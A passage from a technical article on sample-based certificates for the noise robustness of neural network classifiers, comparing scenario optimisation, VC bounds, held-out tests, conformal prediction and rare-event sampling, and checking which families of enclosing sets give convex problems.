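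The user cannot choose ε in advance, because k is known only after the problem is solved. If k turns out too large, the user has used the samples and may have no useful certificate. A small k also does not make the exact convex formula valid. Campi and colleagues construct a decision rule whose answer is always determined by two samples, yet it violates new constraints more often than the formula with p = 2 allows. Under that rule, adding a constraint that the current answer already satisfies can change the answer, which never happens in optimisation with a unique solution.

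*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) states a tighter version of ε(k) that also holds for nonconvex problems. For 581 samples, δ = 0.00001 and k = 3, it gives about 3.7%, compared with 5.9% from the formula above and 2.8% from the convex theorem.

Gallo and colleagues also obtain a guarantee in advance for one type of nonconvex problem, in which each constraint has the form g(θ) ≤ b(ξ), with the unknown θ and the noise ξ on separate sides. With q such inequalities, only the smallest sampled value of each right-hand side matters, so at most q samples determine the feasible region. The convex formula then applies with q in place of p, however irregular g is, and the guarantee covers every feasible solution as well as the best one.

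Enclosing network outputs in a polygon with fixed side directions is a problem of this type. Each side requires a weighted sum of the output's entries to stay below a limit that depends on θ, so q is the number of sides. Enclosing the outputs in a disc is not a problem of this type, because the disc's constraint does not separate the output from the centre in this way.

The structure also greatly reduces computation. Gallo and colleagues scheduled four power generators against real Spanish electricity demand, a problem with 480 variables, 384 of them binary. Searching for a support sub-sample took 4 hours and 33 minutes on average. Counting the samples that attain the smallest right-hand sides took half a millisecond and gave only slightly weaker bounds.

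### Guarantees in advance from VC dimension

For the sets Anderson and Sojoudi use, a prior guarantee exists that does not rely on convexity. They insist on convexity partly because, they say, prior guarantees are in general not possible for nonconvex scenario problems. The bands above show that they are right about nonconvex problems as a class.

It comes from learning theory and depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the candidate sets. This is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that, for every selection of them, some candidate set contains exactly the selected points. Discs can do this for the three corners of a triangle, but not for any four points. In n dimensions, Euclidean balls and half-spaces both have VC dimension n + 1. The bands have infinite VC dimension.

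The proof imagines a second batch of N samples. Suppose some candidate set contains all of the first batch but has a violation probability above ε. When N is at least 8/ε, this set will miss at least εN/2 of the second batch with probability at least one half. Now pool the two batches and divide them again at random. If a set misses k of the 2N samples, the probability that all k land in the second batch is at most 2^(−k). The number of sets is usually infinite, but sets that contain the same samples count as one. For VC dimension d, the number of different cases is at most

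S = C(2N, 0) + C(2N, 1) + … + C(2N, d).

The probability that some candidate set fits all N samples but has a violation probability above ε is therefore at most 2S·2^(−εN/2). Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth published this form of the bound in 1989. For the disc, with d = 3, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001, it requires 2,041 samples, about six times as many as the convex theorem requires.

In return, the guarantee holds simultaneously for every disc that contains all the samples, whereas the convex theorem covers only the exact optimum. The user can therefore stop the solver early, use a nonconvex objective or draw the disc by hand.

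*Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (Lauer, 2023) develops uniform bounds of this kind that do not explicitly depend on the number of variables. The bounds take into account the margin by which each sample satisfies its constraint, and they are the same for convex and nonconvex problems. They are meant for problems with many variables and do not help for a disc with three parameters, because one term in the basic version equals √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), and reducing this term alone to 0.05 takes 2,303 samples when δ = 0.00001.

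Convexity can also give a guarantee where VC theory gives none. For any n, we can place 2ⁿ points on a circle in the plane, one for each subset of n constraints, and let constraint i allow the polygon spanned by the points whose subsets include i. Each constraint is convex, and each point satisfies exactly the constraints in its subset. Since n can be arbitrarily large, a family that includes these constraints for every n has infinite VC dimension. The convex theorem still applies, with p = 2.

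### Testing on held-out samples

The simplest alternative is to fit the set by any method and then test it on M fresh samples. Once the set is fixed, each test fails independently with probability V, so binomial statistics are enough to bound V. Shang and You (2019), in *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests*, compare two standard upper bounds on V for a solution that fails 10 of 100 tests, at a confidence parameter of 0.000001. The Chernoff bound is 36.28%, and the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is 30.45%.

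To certify ε = 0.05 at δ = 0.00001 with the exact bound, a user needs 225 tests without a failure, or 324 tests with at most two failures. The disc in the convex theorem also requires 324 samples, because both calculations find the number of coin flips at which fewer than three heads becomes sufficiently unlikely. In general, fitting p variables requires as many samples as testing a fixed set and allowing p − 1 failures.

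The test needs samples beyond those used for fitting, and it can reject a good set. Suppose the user fits the smallest disc to 324 outputs and requires it to contain all of 225 fresh ones. The disc passes only if the two or three support points of the combined 549 samples are all among the first 324, which has a probability between 20% and 35%. A longer test that allows some failures is less likely to reject a good set. With 1,000 fresh samples, up to 22 failures are acceptable, and the disc misses new outputs with an average probability of at most 3/325, so the expected number of failures is at most about nine. If a set fails, adjusting it and retesting it on the same samples is invalid, because the adjusted set is no longer independent of them. Each new attempt needs fresh samples and its own share of δ.

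The table compares the sample sizes for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001. The ball in ten dimensions could enclose the ten scores of a digit classifier.

| Method | Needs convexity? | Disc (p = 3) | Ball in ten dimensions (p = 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact convex theorem | Yes | 324 | 613 |
| Simple condition | Yes | 581 | 901 |
| Improved ε(k), if k turns out to equal p | No | 433 | 737 |
| VC bound | No | 2,041 | about 5,600 |
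| Held-out test, up to 22 failures | No | 1,000 plus fitting | 1,000 plus fitting |

These differences matter more when samples are harder to obtain. Running a small network a few thousand times takes little time, so a user with a nonconvex shape that fits the outputs closely can use the VC bound or a held-out test. The convex theorem requires fewer samples, which is a greater advantage when each one requires a long simulation or a physical trial. For convex problems where more data arrive after the fit, Shang and You give a bound that combines the number of support constraints with the number of failed tests. In their aircraft-control example, it was tighter than the bounds that used only one of these numbers.

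## One variable: bounding the probability of misclassification

Anderson and Sojoudi's simplest certificate has one unknown, a lower bound r on the margin. The scenario problem is then small enough to solve without optimisation software.

### The smallest sampled margin

Let g(X) be the margin of the correct class over one rival class at the noisy input X. The probabilistic robustness level r̄(ε) is the solution of this problem:

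maximise r subject to P(g(X) ≥ r) ≥ 1 − ε.

Drawing N noisy inputs x₁, …, x_N and imposing one constraint for each turns the problem into a linear program:

maximise r subject to g(xⱼ) ≥ r for j = 1, …, N.

Its solution r̂ is the smallest of the N sampled margins, which is the largest value that satisfies every constraint. The user therefore runs the network N times and keeps the smallest margin. If it is zero or more, the certificate gives an upper bound of ε on the probability that the rival class beats the correct one.

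In their longer paper, Anderson and Sojoudi reach the same rule from a more general problem. They look for a half-space that contains all the sampled outputs and whose lowest safety level is as high as possible. This level is minus infinity unless the half-space's boundary is parallel to the boundary of the safe set, so they only have to choose the position of the half-space's boundary. For a ten-class network, this cuts the number of variables from 11 to one. At ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the simple condition from the previous section requires 25,026 samples instead of 45,026.

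### From 25,026 samples to 11,508

The exact condition requires fewer than half as many, and with one variable its proof is short. The bound r̂ is too high only if all N sampled margins exceed r̄(ε). A single margin exceeds r̄(ε) with probability at most 1 − ε, since otherwise some larger r would also satisfy the chance constraint. The samples are independent, so

P(r̂ > r̄(ε)) ≤ (1 − ε)ᴺ.

The right-hand side is at most δ when N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)), which gives 11,508 samples for a risk level of 0.1%. A user who has already run 25,026 samples without a failure can claim a risk level of 0.046% instead. For risk levels of 10% and 25%, the exact condition requires 110 and 41 samples, whereas Anderson and Sojoudi used 251 and 101. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene derived a sample size of this kind for control systems in the 1990s, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*.

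### A test with zero failures

The smallest margin is zero or more exactly when the rival class never wins in N runs. The certificate is therefore the classical acceptance test that allows zero failures in N trials. (For δ = 0.05 the required N is about 3/ε, which statisticians know as the rule of three.)

The optimisation adds a value for the margin. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, Anderson and Sojoudi report an average r̂ of 14.11 under uniform noise of radius 0.01, 10.25 at radius 0.1 and −7.21 at radius 0.5. The network passes at both smaller radii, but its average margin falls by more than a quarter between them. The user can also choose the required margin after seeing the samples, because r̂ ≤ r̄(ε) covers every threshold up to r̂. If a compressed version of the network changes each score by at most 1, the margin changes by at most 2, so a certificate with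 r̂ = 10.25 carries over to the compressed version without new samples.

Margins are not comparable between networks, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten multiplies its margins by ten without changing any decision. Averages over several images can also hide failures. For a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the average r̂ at radius 0.5 and ε = 0.001 is 6.89, yet two of the ten images fail the test.

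Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, had proposed a similar test for commercial aviation, where the computation required by an earlier deterministic method grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Zakrzewski's test is Bayesian and starts by treating every value of the failure probability V between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After N runs without a failure, the probability that V exceeds ε is (1 − ε)ᴺ⁺¹. For the same ε and δ, the test requires 11,507 runs, one fewer than the classical test. The simpler condition that Anderson and Sojoudi quote, N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ) − 1, gives 11,512.

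The classical test reduces the sample size from the order of 1/ε² to the order of 1/ε without the Bayesian assumption, although Anderson and Sojoudi credit the assumption with this reduction. The assumption does make it possible to calculate the probability that a certificate already issued is false, which δ does not give. That probability is only as reliable as the assumption. A uniform prior gives a 99.9% chance, before any test, that the network fails more than once in a thousand times. Zakrzewski calls this choice very conservative, but it would be too optimistic for a batch of networks that all fail slightly too often.

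In Anderson and Sojoudi's comparison, both methods certified the same percentage of images in every configuration. They must give the same result on the same samples, since each accepts a network exactly when no sample fails.

### Searching for the largest noise radius

Each test covers only one noise distribution, so Anderson and Sojoudi use bisection over the noise radius to find how much noise a network can withstand. The noise changes each pixel independently by a uniformly distributed amount up to that radius. If r̂ is negative at the current radius, the search moves to a smaller one, and otherwise to a larger one. Each step needs N fresh samples because the noise distribution changes with the radius. On a laptop, the search took between one and nine minutes per network at ε = 0.001, and at most 1.5 seconds at ε = 0.25. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore suggest a quick first search at a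 large ε, followed by a full one.

They then checked the radii with a Monte Carlo estimate. For each network, they drew more than 48,000 new noisy versions of one image at the radius found and measured the share on which the correct class beat the rival. The table gives this share, along with the radius averaged over ten images.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Radius, ε = 0.001 | Correct in check | Radius, ε = 0.25 | Correct in check |
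|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 20 | 0.350 | 100.000% | 0.541 | 99.688% |
| 3 × 20 | 0.351 | 99.994% | 0.577 | 99.806% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.607 | 99.994% | 0.855 | 99.904% |
| 3 × 1,024 | 0.645 | 99.996% | 0.871 | 99.844% |
| 4 × 1,024 | 0.569 | 100.000% | 0.827 | 99.904% |

All the networks meet the requirement by a wide margin. With ε = 0.25 the user accepts a failure rate of 25%, but the networks fail at most 0.3% of the time. The margin is wide because of the zero-failure rule. A network has a reasonable chance of completing 101 runs without a failure only if it fails in well under 1% of cases, so the search stops at a radius where failures are still that rare. The radii are valid, but the networks would also meet the requirement at larger ones, although Anderson and Sojoudi describe these radii as the largest.

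The radius found also varies from one search to the next. Over 30 searches on random linear classifiers with 50 inputs and ten classes, the radius averaged 0.374 with a standard deviation of about 0.014 at ε = 0.001, and 0.607 with a standard deviation of about 0.08 at ε = 0.25.

Anderson and Sojoudi state that the search's final radius is valid with probability at least 1 − δ, but their theorem covers only one test, and a search of k steps runs k tests. A false pass at any step can lead the search to a radius that is too large. By the union bound, the probability of at least one false pass is at most kδ, which is 0.0001 for ten steps at δ = 0.00001. Using δ/k in each test restores the 1 − δ guarantee and, for ten steps, raises the exact sample size per test from 11,508 to 13,809. Alternatively, the user can search by any method and then test the chosen radius once with fresh samples.

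The gap does not invalidate the published radii, because the simple condition requires many more samples than necessary. With 25,026 samples, a network that fails more than once in a thousand times passes with probability below 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The search would need more than 700,000 steps before the total probability of wrongly passing such a network could reach 0.00001.

A certificate at one radius also does not cover smaller radii. For an image of 784 pixels, halving the radius shrinks the region to 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of its original volume, so samples from the full region practically never land in the smaller one. A pocket of misclassified inputs close to the clean image would go undetected. Failures usually become more common as the noise grows, but if the actual noise radius is known, the test should use it.

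### One rival class or all nine

For each image, Anderson and Sojoudi picked one rival class at random and certified the margin against that class alone. They call the result a bound on the probability of misclassification, but in a ten-class problem, an image of a 4 that noise never turns into a 7 may still turn into a 9. The smallest of the nine margins is never larger than one picked at random, so the radii for misclassification into any other class can be no larger than those in the table. Anderson and Sojoudi do not report the difference.

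Their longer paper handles several half-spaces with a separate certificate for each, splitting both ε and δ between them and drawing independent samples for each. For nine rival classes at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the simple condition requires 264,783 samples per class, or about 2.4 million in total. One set of 264,783 samples would be enough for all nine classes, because the union bound doesn't require the samples for different classes to be independent of each other.

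The other option from the first section, using the smallest of the nine margins, needs far fewer samples. This margin is still a single number, so the one-variable argument applies unchanged and 11,508 samples cover every rival class at once. A footnote in the longer paper allows such a safety level, and Webb and colleagues had already used it in 2018, with the sign reversed.

### Allowing some failures

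As with the held-out test in the previous section, allowing some failures makes the certificate less likely to reject a good network. The user chooses the number of permitted failures, m, in advance and takes the (m + 1)-th smallest margin as r̂. This bound is too high only if at most m of the N samples have a margin of r̄(ε) or less. N must therefore be large enough that, at a failure rate of ε, the binomial probability of at most m failures in N samples does not exceed δ. This is the exact formula from the previous section with m + 1 in place of p.

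With 25,026 samples, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, the condition allows six failures, so the user could have taken the seventh-smallest margin instead of the smallest without needing more samples or lowering the confidence. The table shows how much this helps. Its last two rows refer to the toy network from the first section, which fails 5% of the time under uniform noise. Every test in the table has δ = 0.00001 or less.

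| True failure rate | Accepted risk ε | Runs | Failures allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 11,508 | 0 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 25,026 | 0 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 25,026 | 6 | 99% |
| 5% | 10% | 110 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 10% | 1,000 | 61 | 95% |

Extra samples make a good network less likely to pass under the zero-failure rule. They help only when the number of permitted failures grows with the number of samples.

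In the scenario approach, this means that the user discards the m samples with the lowest margins and solves the linear program for the rest. Discarding samples usually loosens the bound. For a convex problem with p variables and an arbitrary rule for choosing which samples to discard, the general bound contains an extra factor C(m + p − 1, m). This factor is 28 for a disc (p = 3) with six discarded samples, but it is 1 when p = 1, so it does not loosen the one-variable bound.

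The same calculation appears in conformal prediction, a method that attaches guaranteed error rates to predictions. It gives each calibration sample a score that is higher for more unusual samples, sorts the scores and picks one as a threshold. If the score is the negative of the margin, this means using the (m + 1)-th smallest margin as the threshold. The standard guarantee is that a new input's margin falls below this threshold with probability at most (m + 1)/(N + 1), because by symmetry the new input is equally likely to have any of the N + 1 ranks when sorted together with the N samples.

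With m = 0 and ε = 0.001, this takes only 999 samples, but the guarantee is an average over the draw of the samples. With 999 samples, the probability that the bound is too high can be as high as 37% (0.999⁹⁹⁹). Lowering that probability to 0.00001 again requires 11,508 samples.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves that choosing a conformal threshold is a one-variable scenario problem with discarded samples. For continuous scores, the probability that a new sample exceeds the threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters m + 1 and N − m, which gives the binomial condition above with equality. The paper also works in the other direction, using conformal prediction to derive the known average violation probability, p/(N + 1), for fully supported convex problems. The exact law is a large improvement on another bound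 in the conformal literature, which adds a safety term of √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) to the quantile. Reducing that term to 0.001 takes about 5.8 million samples.

Calafiore (2026), in a follow-up also called *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extended the second direction to problems with discarded samples. A new sample can violate the old solution only if the algorithm, rerun with that sample included, would discard it or need it to determine the solution. So if at most ζ samples ever determine the solution, the average violation probability is at most (m + ζ)/(N + 1). The argument does not require convexity, but it bounds only the average, so for a single margin the exact law is stronger.

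Calafiore also applies the union bound to certificates with unequal risk levels, all computed from the same samples. Separate certificates are therefore useful for a classifier when some errors are worse than others, because the user can give the dangerous rival classes a smaller share of the risk. In Calafiore's simulated control problem, the average probability of breaking the output limit ranged from 0.25% to 1.7% across three ways of dividing a total risk of 22% over four time steps. The more cautious divisions allowed smaller control inputs.

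### Very small risk levels

The number of runs grows in proportion to 1/ε. With δ = 0.00001 and no failures allowed, a risk level of 10⁻⁶ takes about 11.5 million runs and 10⁻⁹ takes about 11.5 billion. Webb and colleagues needed about twenty minutes for five billion runs of a small image classifier, and about an hour for five million runs of a larger one with two million parameters. At those speeds, certifying a risk level of 10⁻⁹ would take about 46 minutes for the small network and 96 days for the larger one.

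Estimating a small failure probability takes even more runs than bounding it. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), plain sampling needs about 100 million runs to estimate a probability near 10⁻⁶ with an error of 10%.

Webb and colleagues avoid most of this cost with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. In their main experiments it works as follows:

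1. Draw 10,000 noisy inputs and sort them by margin.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins, and take the highest margin among them as the current level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again. Move each copy through up to 1,000 small random steps that respect the noise distribution, rejecting any step that would raise its margin above the level.
4. Repeat the sorting and selection until the level reaches zero.

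The estimate is the product of the fractions kept, so six rounds that each keep one tenth give 10⁻⁶. If the network never fails, the level never reaches zero, and the algorithm stops once the product falls below a preset minimum. With 1,000 steps per copy, each round takes about ten million runs. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about 60 million runs, more than the zero-failure test requires for the same probability. For 10⁻⁹, it takes about 90 million runs, less than a hundredth of the number the test requires.

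They tried the method on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had shown that 172 of 500 properties the network should have can fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs took about three minutes and found no failures for the eight properties where they are rarest. Plain sampling could still have supported a certificate for those eight, because finding no failures in ten billion runs bounds the failure probability at about 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ with δ = 0.00001.

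Splitting gives no such bound when it finds no failures. Its estimate is correct on average only if the random steps spread the copies perfectly over the inputs below each level. In practice, all the surviving copies may gather around one low point where the margin is still above zero, while a small region of failures lies elsewhere. More steps reduce this risk, but no finite number removes it for every network. The networks for colour photographs needed more steps than those for digits.

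Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures common and corrects for this by weighting each input. It is difficult to know where the failures are. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applied importance sampling to a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, using a version that searches for the most likely failure points one after another. Even this small network had a huge number of such points.

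*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) obtains a proved bound for control systems by mixing the true noise distribution with one concentrated on suspected failures. If half the draws come from the true distribution, no importance weight exceeds 2, and standard inequalities for bounded quantities apply. The method improves on plain sampling only for failure regions that its exploration has found, because a missed region appears only in the draws from the true distribution. *SCARCE* (2026), a refinement of splitting, learns from data how close an input is to failure. It reduced the average error on digit misclassification by a factor of 400 to 500 relative to a traditional version. Its theory limits how far the running estimate can rise, which bounds overestimation, but a certificate has to show that the true failure probability is not much higher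 than the estimate.

Any method that only runs the network on chosen inputs needs on the order of 1/ε runs for some networks. Suppose one network never fails, and divide the possible inputs into about 1/ε regions, each with a probability slightly above ε. A second network is identical except that it fails throughout one region picked at random. With n runs, the chance of hitting that region is at most about nε, and without a hit the two networks give the same results. A method that certifies the first network at least half the time therefore certifies the second with probability at least about 1/2 − nε. To keep this below a small δ, n must be at least about 1/(2ε), or 500,000 runs for ε = 10⁻⁶. Certifying with far fewer runs requires information about the inside of the network, such as limits on how quickly its scores can change.

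## Enclosing the outputs in a set: when the sampled problem is convex

The smallest sampled margin bounds how safe the outputs are but does not show where they are. For the network that steers a physical system, such a bound can limit the first state variable to values above −0.05 but leaves the second unrestricted. An engineer who needs to know where the system will end up, perhaps because another controller takes over from there, needs a bounded set that contains the final state with high probability. In their longer paper, Anderson and Sojoudi choose this set from a family, such as all discs, and use the same set to certify safety. Whether finding the best set is a convex problem depends on the family and on the numbers used to describe its members.

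### From an enclosing set to a lower bound

As before, θ is a list of p numbers, such as the centre and radius of a disc, and h(θ) is the set of outputs that it describes. Mathematicians call the rule h a set-valued map. The lowest safety level in the set is

r̂(θ) = inf aᵀy + b, over every y in h(θ).

If h(θ) is an ε-cover, so that it contains the random output with probability at least 1 − ε, then r̂(θ) is a lower bound on the probabilistic robustness level r̄(ε). The proof takes one line. Every point of h(θ) has a safety level of at least r̂(θ), so

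P(s(f(X)) ≥ r̂(θ)) ≥ P(f(X) ∈ h(θ)) ≥ 1 − ε.

So r̂(θ) satisfies the chance constraint that defines r̄(ε), and since r̄(ε) is the largest number that does, r̂(θ) ≤ r̄(ε). An ε-cover with r̂(θ) ≥ 0 therefore certifies the network, whatever the cover's shape and however the user found it.

The bound can be loose, because an ε-cover may include large regions that no output reaches, and the lowest safety level may occur in one of them. If all the outputs lie on a line segment, for example, a disc containing the segment extends far beyond it on both sides, whereas a thin ellipse stays close to it. The half-space of all points with a safety level of at least r̄(ε) is an ε-cover that makes the bound exact, but it is unbounded and so gives little information about where the outputs lie.

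Anderson and Sojoudi also combine covers. If each of m sets contains the output with probability at least 1 − ε/m, their intersection is an ε-cover by the union bound. Unions help when the noise follows one of q known distributions and the user does not know which. The user fits one set to samples from each distribution, with δ/q in place of δ, and takes the union. The lowest safety level over the union is the smallest of the lowest levels over the q sets. For discs with ε = 0.05, δ = 0.00001 and three candidate distributions, the simple condition requires 625 samples per distribution, up from 581 for a single known distribution.

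### The problem and its sampled version

To find a set that is both safe and small, Anderson and Sojoudi pose this problem:

maximise r̂(θ) − λv(θ) over θ in Θ, subject to P(f(X) ∈ h(θ)) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here Θ is the set of allowed parameters, v is a nonnegative convex function that grows with the size of the set, and the weight λ ≥ 0 determines how much a small set matters relative to a safe one. The chance constraint can be nonconvex even for intervals, as shown in an earlier section. The scenario problem replaces it with the N constraints yⱼ ∈ h(θ), one for each sampled output.

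The sampled problem is not always convex. For some families, the θ that satisfy yⱼ ∈ h(θ) do not form a convex set. The objective r̂(θ) can also make the problem hard, because it is a minimum over y and is easy to maximise only if it is concave in θ.

### Three sufficient conditions

Theorem 1 of the paper states that the scenario problem is convex under three conditions:

1. The allowed parameters Θ are the solutions of convex inequalities.
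2. Inequalities hᵢ(y, θ) ≤ 0 define the set h(θ), and each hᵢ is convex in θ for every fixed y.
3. The set-valued map h is concave.

A map is concave if, for any θ₁ and θ₂ in Θ and any t between 0 and 1,

h(tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂) ⊆ t h(θ₁) + (1 − t) h(θ₂),

where the right-hand side is the set of all averages ty₁ + (1 − t)y₂ of a point y₁ in h(θ₁) and a point y₂ in h(θ₂). The set at the averaged parameter must not stick out beyond the average of the two sets. If the inclusion holds the other way round, the map is convex, and if both hold, it is affine. The names are easy to mix up: an interval from −ρ(θ) to ρ(θ) is a concave map when ρ is a convex function.

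The third condition makes r̂ concave. Let θₜ = tθ₁ + (1 − t)θ₂ and take any y in h(θₜ). Because the map is concave, y = ty₁ + (1 − t)y₂ for some y₁ in h(θ₁) and y₂ in h(θ₂). The safety level is affine, so

s(y) = t s(y₁) + (1 − t) s(y₂) ≥ t r̂(θ₁) + (1 − t) r̂(θ₂).

Every y in h(θₜ) satisfies this inequality, so r̂(θₜ) does too, and r̂ is concave. Since v is convex, subtracting λv keeps the objective concave. The constraint yⱼ ∈ h(θ) means hᵢ(yⱼ, θ) ≤ 0 for every i, and these inequalities are convex in θ because yⱼ is fixed.

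If the map h is convex, the sampled constraints are convex. Suppose an output y lies in both h(θ₁) and h(θ₂). Any weighted average of y with itself is y, so by convexity y also lies in h(θₜ). A concave map gives a concave objective, and an affine map gives both convex sampled constraints and a concave objective.

### What the conditions are needed for

Convexity lets standard software find the best set. It also justifies the sample size used to claim that the set is an ε-cover. The scenario theorem uses Helly's theorem to limit the number of support constraints, and that step requires the set of better parameters to be convex, which it is because the objective is concave.

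The lower bound on safety requires none of this. If a set contains all N sampled outputs, its lowest safety level is at most the smallest sampled one. By the one-variable argument of the previous section, the smallest sampled safety level is at most r̄(ε) with confidence 1 − δ, and for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.00001 this guarantee takes only 225 samples. So r̂(θ) is a valid bound for an enclosing set from any family, even one the user drew by hand after seeing the samples. Anderson and Sojoudi instead derive the bound from the ε-cover property, which takes 324 samples for a disc even by the exact formula. The extra samples are needed only to guarantee where the outputs lie.

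### Testing families of sets

The table applies the conditions to common families in n dimensions.

| Family | Unknowns | Sampled constraints convex? | r̂ concave? | Number of variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls in a fixed norm | Centre, radius | Yes | Yes | n + 1 |
| Boxes | Lower and upper corners | Yes | Yes | 2n |
| Half-spaces uᵀy + d ≥ 0 | u, d | Yes | No | n + 1 |
| Polytopes with fixed side directions | Position of each side | Yes | No | One per side |
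| Ellipsoids ‖Ay − q‖ ≤ 1 | A, q | Yes | No | n(n + 3)/2 |
| Ellipsoids (y − c)ᵀP⁻¹(y − c) ≤ 1 | c, P | Yes | No | n(n + 3)/2 |
| Ellipsoids y = c + Lz, ‖z‖ ≤ 1 | c, L | No | Yes | n(n + 3)/2 |

**Balls.** Every point of a ball with centre c and radius ρ has the form c + ρz, where ‖z‖ ≤ 1. Its safety level is aᵀc + b + ρaᵀz. The smallest value of aᵀz over the unit ball is −‖a‖*, where the dual norm ‖a‖* is the largest value. Hence

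r̂(c, ρ) = aᵀc + b − ρ‖a‖*,

which is affine in the centre and radius. For a classifier's margin, where a has one entry 1 and one entry −1, ‖a‖* is √2 for Euclidean balls and 2 for cubes. The map is affine because averaging two balls gives the ball with the average centre and the average radius. The same holds for any fixed convex shape, such as a triangle, that the user may move and enlarge but not rotate or distort.

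With λ = 0 and Euclidean balls, the best r̂ normally equals the smallest sampled safety level. If one sample alone has the lowest level, a large enough ball can touch the plane of that level at this sample and contain all the other samples. No enclosing ball can give a better r̂, since each must contain that sample. Every larger ball that touches the plane there gives the same r̂, so the solution is not unique, and applying the scenario theorem requires a tie-break rule, such as taking the smallest of these balls. With v = ρ² and λ > 0, the solution is unique because the penalised objective determines the radius, and for that radius only one centre has the highest safety level.

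**Boxes.** A box l ≤ y ≤ u has its lowest safety level at a corner:

r̂(l, u) = b + Σ aᵢlᵢ over the positive aᵢ + Σ aᵢuᵢ over the negative aᵢ.

This is linear, and so are the constraints l ≤ yⱼ ≤ u. If v is the sum of the side lengths, the scenario problem is a linear program. It needs no solver. Raising l or lowering u never reduces r̂ and always shrinks the box, so for any λ > 0 the solution is the smallest box around the samples.

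A box can certify less than a ball. Suppose a two-class network gives the scores (3, 1) and (5, 4) on two samples, with margins of 2 and 1. The smallest box containing both samples has a corner at (3, 4), which combines the lower score of the correct class with the higher score of the other class, so r̂ is −1. A disc of radius 9.2 can contain both samples and give an r̂ of 1. The smallest disc containing them gives an r̂ of about −1.05, slightly worse than the box.

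**Half-spaces.** If the half-space is written as uᵀy + d ≥ 0, each sample gives a linear constraint on u and d. The lowest safety level is minus infinity unless u = κa for some κ > 0, in which case it is b − d/κ. This level is not a concave function of u and d. Suppose b = 0. The pair κ = 1, d = −1 describes the half-space aᵀy ≥ 1, and κ = 3, d = 3 describes aᵀy ≥ −1, so their lowest safety levels are 1 and −1, which average 0. The average parameters, κ = 2 and d = 1, describe aᵀy ≥ −0.5, whose lowest safety level is −0.5, below that average.

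Theorem 1 therefore does not apply, although Anderson and Sojoudi use this family for their experiments with classifiers. They instead reduce the problem by hand to the one-variable linear program of the previous section. Linear programming duality turns r̂ into b − μd, where a = μu. They then take r = b − μd as the new variable and multiply each sampled constraint by μ. This shows that the conditions of Theorem 1 are sufficient but not necessary. Fixing u = a from the start would have satisfied them, since moving a half-space with a fixed direction is an affine map.

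A poor choice of variables can also make the constraints non-convex, even when another choice would make them convex. Suppose the user describes intervals by a centre c and the logarithm η of the half-width. An interval contains a sampled output of 0 when |c| ≤ e^η. The pairs c = 1, η = 0 and c = 7, η = 2 both satisfy this constraint, but their average, c = 4, η = 1, does not, because e is about 2.72.

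**Polytopes.** Suppose the sides have fixed directions but free positions. The sampled constraints are then linear, but r̂ need not be concave, because a side can be redundant. For example, if a single output y has two upper limits d₁ and d₂, only the smaller limit matters. The pairs (1, 3) and (3, 1) both allow y up to 1, while their average (2, 2) allows y up to 2. If the safety level is −y, then r̂ is −1 for both pairs and −2 for the average.

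The lack of convexity again does little harm. Moving every side inwards until it touches a sample can only raise r̂ and shrink the polytope, so this gives an optimal solution for every λ. The a priori guarantee for such polytopes from the section on sampling still holds, since it does not require convexity.

### Ellipsoids of free shape

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) names boxes and ellipsoids as typical families of sets for estimating a system's reachable states from samples. Ellipsoids fit slanted clouds of outputs much better than balls or boxes. If the only goal is to find the smallest ellipsoid containing the sampled outputs, the problem is convex. *DaDRA* (2021), a Python library for such estimates, writes an ellipsoid as ‖Ay − q‖ ≤ 1, with a symmetric matrix A and a vector q, and minimises −log det A. This minimises the ellipsoid's volume, which is proportional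 to 1/det A. The objective is convex in A, and the sampled constraints ‖Ayⱼ − q‖ ≤ 1 are convex in A and q.

Adding r̂ to the objective destroys convexity. In one dimension, the ellipsoid is an interval with centre q/A and half-width 1/A, so its lower end is (q − 1)/A. With safety level y, this lower end is r̂:

| A | q | Interval | r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | [2, 4] | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | [0, 0.67] | 0 |
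| 2 | 2 | [0.5, 1.5] | 0.5 |

The third row averages the parameters of the first two, but its r̂ is 0.5, below their average of 1, so r̂ is not concave in those parameters. The objective is linear in q with a slope that depends on A. No such function is concave, so putting a larger weight on volume does not help.

The other usual description has a centre c and a positive definite matrix P, and the ellipsoid contains every y with (y − c)ᵀP⁻¹(y − c) ≤ 1. The sampled constraints are convex in c and P. The lowest safety level is

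r̂(c, P) = aᵀc + b − √(aᵀPa),

and a square root with a minus sign is convex, so r̂ has the wrong curvature. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, the values P = 1 and P = 9 give half-widths of 1 and 3. Their average, P = 5, gives 2.24 instead of 2, and r̂ falls to −2.24 instead of −2.

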